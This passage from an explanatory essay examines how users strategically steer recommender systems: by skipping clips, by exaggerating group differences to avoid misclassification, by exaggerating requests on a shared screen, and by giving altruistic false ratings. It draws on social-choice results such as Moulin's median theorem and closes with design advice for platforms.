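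10(1 − s) > 4

The default therefore changes only when s passes 60%. If 55% of users refuse every clip, the feed still opens with one, because the other 45% watch for so long and the algorithm in effect counts minutes instead of people. If clips kept people watching for 20 minutes, 80% of users would have to refuse them.

A more far-sighted algorithm is even harder to shift, because it can use the first clip as a test. If the viewer refuses the clip, the algorithm loses 4 minutes and sends documentaries from then on. If she opens it, the algorithm can keep sending clips. With these numbers, the threshold in Shirali's formula is 6/(10 − 4γ), where γ is the weight the algorithm gives each interaction relative to the one before. The threshold is 75% when γ is 0.5 and about 94% when γ is 0.9.

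Below the threshold, the woman has to refuse a clip at the start of each session to show what she wants, which is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead. Above it, the algorithm predicts that she would refuse a clip and opens with documentaries, so she doesn't have to refuse anything. She would skip clips for the same reason in both cases, but whether she has to depends on what other users do. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, argue that people acting alone can't influence systems trained on so much data, so they have to act together.

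People who prefer gossip clips can also coordinate. Once the feed opens with documentaries, they have to refuse one to get their clips. If they all do so, opening with a documentary brings only 4s minutes, where s is the share of users who refuse clips. Opening with a clip brings 10(1 − s) minutes, which is more until s reaches about 71%. So if 65% of users refuse clips and 35% refuse documentaries, the feed goes back to opening with clips, and both groups are turning down things they would have watched.

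Everyone in this contest might endorse what they are steering towards, so the designer couldn't decide what to show first by examining their motives. He would do better to stop choosing the default by total minutes watched. He could instead choose it by how people rate their evenings the next day, counting each person once, or open with a question about what the viewer is in the mood for.

### Exaggerating the difference

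Haupt and colleagues show how sorting people into groups can make them act as if they differed more than they do. Their main example has a majority, a fairly large minority and three kinds of video. One kind appeals only to the majority, another appeals only to the minority, and mainstream videos appeal to both. New users first see a few random videos. The platform assumes that what they watch reflects what they like, uses it to assign each person to a group, and then shows them that group's videos.

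The platform in the example assigns people to the minority if they watch any minority video or watch nothing. It assigns everyone else to the majority. Suppose people in the minority like nine in ten minority videos and nine in ten mainstream ones. A video they like is worth 1 to them, and what they get after the sorting counts twice as much as what they get before it.

A minority viewer who behaves naively will watch a mainstream video he likes if he sees no minority video he likes. The platform then classifies him as a majority viewer. With these numbers, that happens about 19% of the time. He can prevent it by skipping every mainstream video. He loses 0.30 on average by missing videos he would have enjoyed, but gains about 0.35 by avoiding the mistake, so he skips them. Majority viewers have no such reason to change what they watch.

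In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority viewers also watch minority videos they don't like. This is doubtful, because under the platform's rule someone who skips everything else is already certain to be put in the right group. Watching them could make sense for someone who wants to keep watching mainstream videos and cares a lot about future recommendations.

The example also exaggerates the pressure on people with long viewing histories, because its new users see, on average, only about one video before the platform decides. A platform with a year of someone's viewing data is much less likely to misclassify him because of one popular video.

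Steering can also harm other members of the same group. Haupt and colleagues prove that when one of two groups distorts its viewing, each member of that group would do at least as well if the others stopped. When members skip mainstream videos, the platform learns that people in their group never watch them, so it is even less likely to recognize a member who does.

The woman's skips could also mislead the system about other documentary lovers. Suppose thousands of them skip all gossip to protect their feeds. The company's model infers that documentary lovers never watch gossip, so it classifies a newcomer who loves documentaries but watches two gossip clips a week as a gossip viewer. The thousands sincerely want documentaries, and a designer has good reason to give them what they want, but their skips are poor evidence of what documentary lovers enjoy. The designer could use each person's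 skips to choose that person's videos without using them to describe the group.

Haupt and colleagues suggest several other remedies. A platform could give the minority extra weight in its model, though it might then misclassify more of the majority. It could promise not to learn from mainstream videos, which would let people watch them freely but leave it with less evidence about which group each person belongs to. It could start with videos that people enjoy and that clearly separate the groups. When tastes overlap as much as they do in this example, the platform could stop sorting people and send everyone mainstream videos, since both groups like nine in ten of them.

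### Sharing one screen

A system that makes separate recommendations can at least give each person a different mix, but three housemates who watch television together have to share one. Suppose Amir wants 20% documentaries, Beth wants 40% and Carl wants 90%, with gossip making up the rest. If the system averages their requests, they get 50% documentaries.

Carl wants more than that, so he asks for 100%, and Amir, who wants less, asks for 0%. The average is now about 47%. Their exaggerations have nearly cancelled out, but either of them would do worse by going back to an honest request. If Amir asked for the 20% he actually wants, the share would rise to 53%. Beth can get the 40% she wants by asking for 20%, and at that point nobody can gain by changing their request.

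All three requests are now false, though all three housemates may have thought carefully about what they want. Discounting Carl's request for being strategic would be unfair, because an honest one would have left him worse off. The problem is the averaging, which rewards people for exaggerating.

The system could instead use the median, which is the middle request. If everyone asks honestly, the result is Beth's 40%. If Carl asks for 100%, the middle request is still Beth's. He can change the result only by asking for less than 40%, which would lower the share he wants to raise. Similarly, Amir wants a lower share but could only raise it. Beth already has the share she wants, so none of them has a reason to lie.

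Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that rules of this type are essentially the only ones that meet three conditions: they treat everyone alike, never choose a result when another would suit some people better and nobody worse, and never reward anyone for misreporting a favourite. Any rule that meets these conditions must take the median of people's favourites and a set of fixed extra votes, one fewer than the number of people. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates this theorem. For three housemates, the rule needs two fixed votes. If one is at 0% and the other at 100%, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

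*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that these rules also resist manipulation by groups. Amir and Carl can't make a deal that benefits both of them, because any move away from 40% takes the result further from what one of them wants.

Moulin's theorem requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite point on a line and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose Carl wants 90% documentaries but would rather have nearly all gossip than a mixture. If he is honest, the median request is 40%. If he asks for 10%, the requests are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the median is 20%, which he prefers, so he gains by lying.

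The theorem also assumes that the options lie on a line, and a choice among three genres doesn't fit on one. If Amir wanted only gossip, Beth only documentaries and Carl only sport, the median request for each genre would be zero.

Even when the condition holds, the ordinary median can ignore a minority completely. If Beth also wanted 20%, the result would be 20% however much Carl loved documentaries. The fixed votes can help here. Placed at one third and two thirds, they give Carl some influence:

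| Rule | Favourites 20%, 40%, 90% | Favourites 20%, 20%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest requests | 50% | 43% |
| Average when everyone exaggerates as far as it helps | 40% | 33% |
| Ordinary median | 40% | 20% |
| Median with fixed votes at 33% and 67% | 40% | 33% |

Averaging exaggerated requests gives the same results here as taking the median with evenly spaced fixed votes. This fits Renault and Trannoy's finding in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2003) that the average follows a median formula when people vote strategically. By using the median, the housemates can therefore reach the same result without working out how far to exaggerate. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof by Freeman and colleagues that this version of the median is the only rule for dividing a budget between two uses that is proportional,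 treats people alike, responds smoothly and removes the motive to lie. Proportional means that if one housemate in three wants only documentaries and the others want none, documentaries get a third of the time.

A designer might still prefer averaging, because exaggeration does limited damage in a large group. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* calculates that if people's true average is one half, strategic voting moves the result by at most about 0.2 either way, whereas the median could be anywhere. But averaging favours people who understand the system. If Carl exaggerates and the others don't think to, he gets 53%.

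Using the median removes the motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether people endorse what they ask for. Carl might ask for 90% documentaries to impress Beth. The designer also has to ask each housemate directly, because the viewing record of a shared television doesn't show who wanted to watch. If the housemates seldom watch together, three separate profiles would serve them better than any combination of their requests.

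### Rating things for other people's sake

Unlike the housemates, who each want something for themselves, some people steer a system to benefit others. *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses groups of users who rate something highly so that the system will recommend it to people who would like it. It cites campaigns on TikTok in which readers deliberately engaged with books by marginalised authors.

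The same three researchers gave a talk, *Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. Its abstract describes the same model, the same source of book data and a survey of users, so the talk presents the same study and doesn't add independent support.

Their learner keeps ratings in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. It then compresses the table by breaking it into patterns of taste and discarding the weak ones. Suppose 100 people rate a thriller 5, four other people rate a puppet film 5, and each group rates the other film 0. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for the thriller and 10 for the puppet film. If the learner discards anything with a strength of 15 or less, it drops the puppet fans' pattern and recommends the thriller to all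 104 people.

If 50 thriller fans give the puppet film a false rating of 2, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 13.8, which is still too low. If they give it a 3, the strength rises to about 17.2 and the learner keeps the pattern. The puppet fans then get their film, and the thriller fans still get the thriller because they rated it higher. Each person gets a separate recommendation, so the thriller fans can help the puppet fans and lose almost nothing themselves, whereas people who vote for someone else's candidate in an election may cause their own to lose.

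Fedorova and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. The people it helps must like only the item in question. The false rating, η, must be lower than the rating each majority user gives their own favourite. The learner's cut-off, α, must be above the strength of every minority pattern in the honest ratings, and must also satisfy

α² < min(σ², Nη² + A) − η√n × V

Here N is the number of people who give the false rating, A is the sum of the item's squared honest ratings, σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, and n is the number of items the majority likes. V is the highest total rating that the N people give to any one of those items. The false ratings have more effect when more people give them and when those people have varied favourites.

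Uprating is guaranteed to work when the inequality holds, but it can also work when the inequality doesn't hold. The puppet film doesn't satisfy the inequality, because all 50 helpers love the same thriller and the right-hand side is 550 − 750 = −200, but the false 3s still rescue the film.

Users with minority tastes gain nothing and still get recommendations they don't want. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that the platform benefits if it values total ratings. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the total includes the false ratings.

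Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people review books. In one simulation, a third or a half of romance readers added reviews in a less popular genre. Total welfare rose by 8% to 10%, and one minority group's welfare rose fifteenfold. The genre that gained most wasn't always the one the romance readers had chosen to help. The results also depended on the cut-off falling within a narrow range, which was 4,948 to 4,976 when a third of romance readers supported children's books. They acknowledge that a real learner might not behave this way.

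In a later, more realistic version of the study, the researchers trained language models to recommend books for young adults, using data from 85,238 Goodreads users. They picked ten authors whose books the model often failed to recommend, and had 80% of the readers of popular books add one of those authors' books to their shelves. Before this, the model recommended the authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test users who had actually shelved them. Afterwards it did so for at least 90%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

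These percentages come from only 10 to 26 test users per author. They also cover only people who wanted the book, so a model that recommended it to everyone would have scored 100%. The general accuracy test might not reveal this problem, because the ten authors' books would rarely come up in it. The 80% participation rate is also very high. In the researchers' survey, only 20 people in 100 had ever engaged with something to affect other people's recommendations, though the researchers expect that smaller groups would also succeed.

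### Whether an altruistic rating is sincere

A thriller fan who gives the puppet film a 3 is misreporting his own taste, but he may fully endorse the preference behind the rating, which is that puppet fans should get to see their film. A designer who accepts both points should leave the 3 out of any estimate of what the fan would enjoy and treat it as a request about other people's feeds.

Such a request has a weaker claim to deference than the woman's skips, because the thriller fan is trying to influence someone else's evenings while she is deciding how to spend her own. Of the 20 survey respondents who had engaged with something to affect other people's recommendations, 16 described promoting sources they liked or morally supported. Twenty respondents, including some of the same people, had avoided engaging with something in order to affect others' feeds. Eight of them wanted to hold back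 material they considered harmful, and seven mentioned politics. They may all have been sincere, but other people might have wanted to see the material they held back.

The designer can instead ask people who followed the recommendation whether they are glad they did. If the puppet fans are glad they saw the film, the false ratings corrected a mistake in the system. If 50 people use the same method to promote a fraudulent investment, the ratings data may look the same, but the people who follow the recommendation will regret it.

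Other people may also lose out. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who promote a song by reordering their playlists, and found that the platform's performance hardly suffered and the losses were spread evenly across other artists. A small loss shared by thousands of musicians seems tolerable when one group of fans does this, but the practice would be harder to defend if every band needed organised fans to be heard.

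The thriller fans had to lie only because the learner discarded the puppet fans' tastes. With a cut-off of 9 instead of 15, it would have kept them, and honest ratings would have been enough. If the company can't store that many patterns, it could add a separate button for recommending a film to others. People could then support a film without claiming to enjoy it.

### When to defer and when to change the rule

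What a designer should do with steered behaviour depends on who receives the result.

| Arrangement | When to defer | When to limit influence | When to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate feeds | The person endorses the preference | Seldom, since other people aren't affected | People can get what they want only by giving up things they enjoy |
| Shared model | When choosing that person's own items | When the behaviour would mislead the model about other people | Honest behaviour gets a group misclassified or overlooked |
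| Shared output | When recording each person's favourite | Always, so that each person counts equally | Exaggerating gets people a better result |

Most feeds combine the first two arrangements. The woman sees her own selection of videos, but the company learns how to choose them partly from other people. The company can therefore follow her skips when choosing her videos and limit what it concludes from them about anyone else.

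Limiting influence has a drawback, though. If the company excluded data from everyone who steers, the model would learn mainly from people who watch whatever appears. Without data from documentary lovers who resist gossip, it would recommend more gossip to newcomers like them. The company would do better to keep these people's data and replace the misleading part. For example, it could ask a sample of them how much they enjoy an occasional gossip clip, and use their answers instead of their skips.

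It is also hard to give each person equal influence. Someone who watches for five hours a day produces far more data than someone who watches for twenty minutes, and one person can open several accounts. A company could give each account the same total weight in the shared model and look for large groups of accounts that act in unison. But people can act in unison in good faith, as the readers who support marginalised authors do, so the company should check how recipients respond before it discounts a campaign.

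When many sincere people distort their behaviour in the same direction, the designer should suspect the system's learning rule. One minority viewer who skips mainstream videos may be tired of them. But if most minority viewers skip them, and start watching again once the company promises not to learn from those videos, the company has been penalising them for enjoying what everyone else enjoys.
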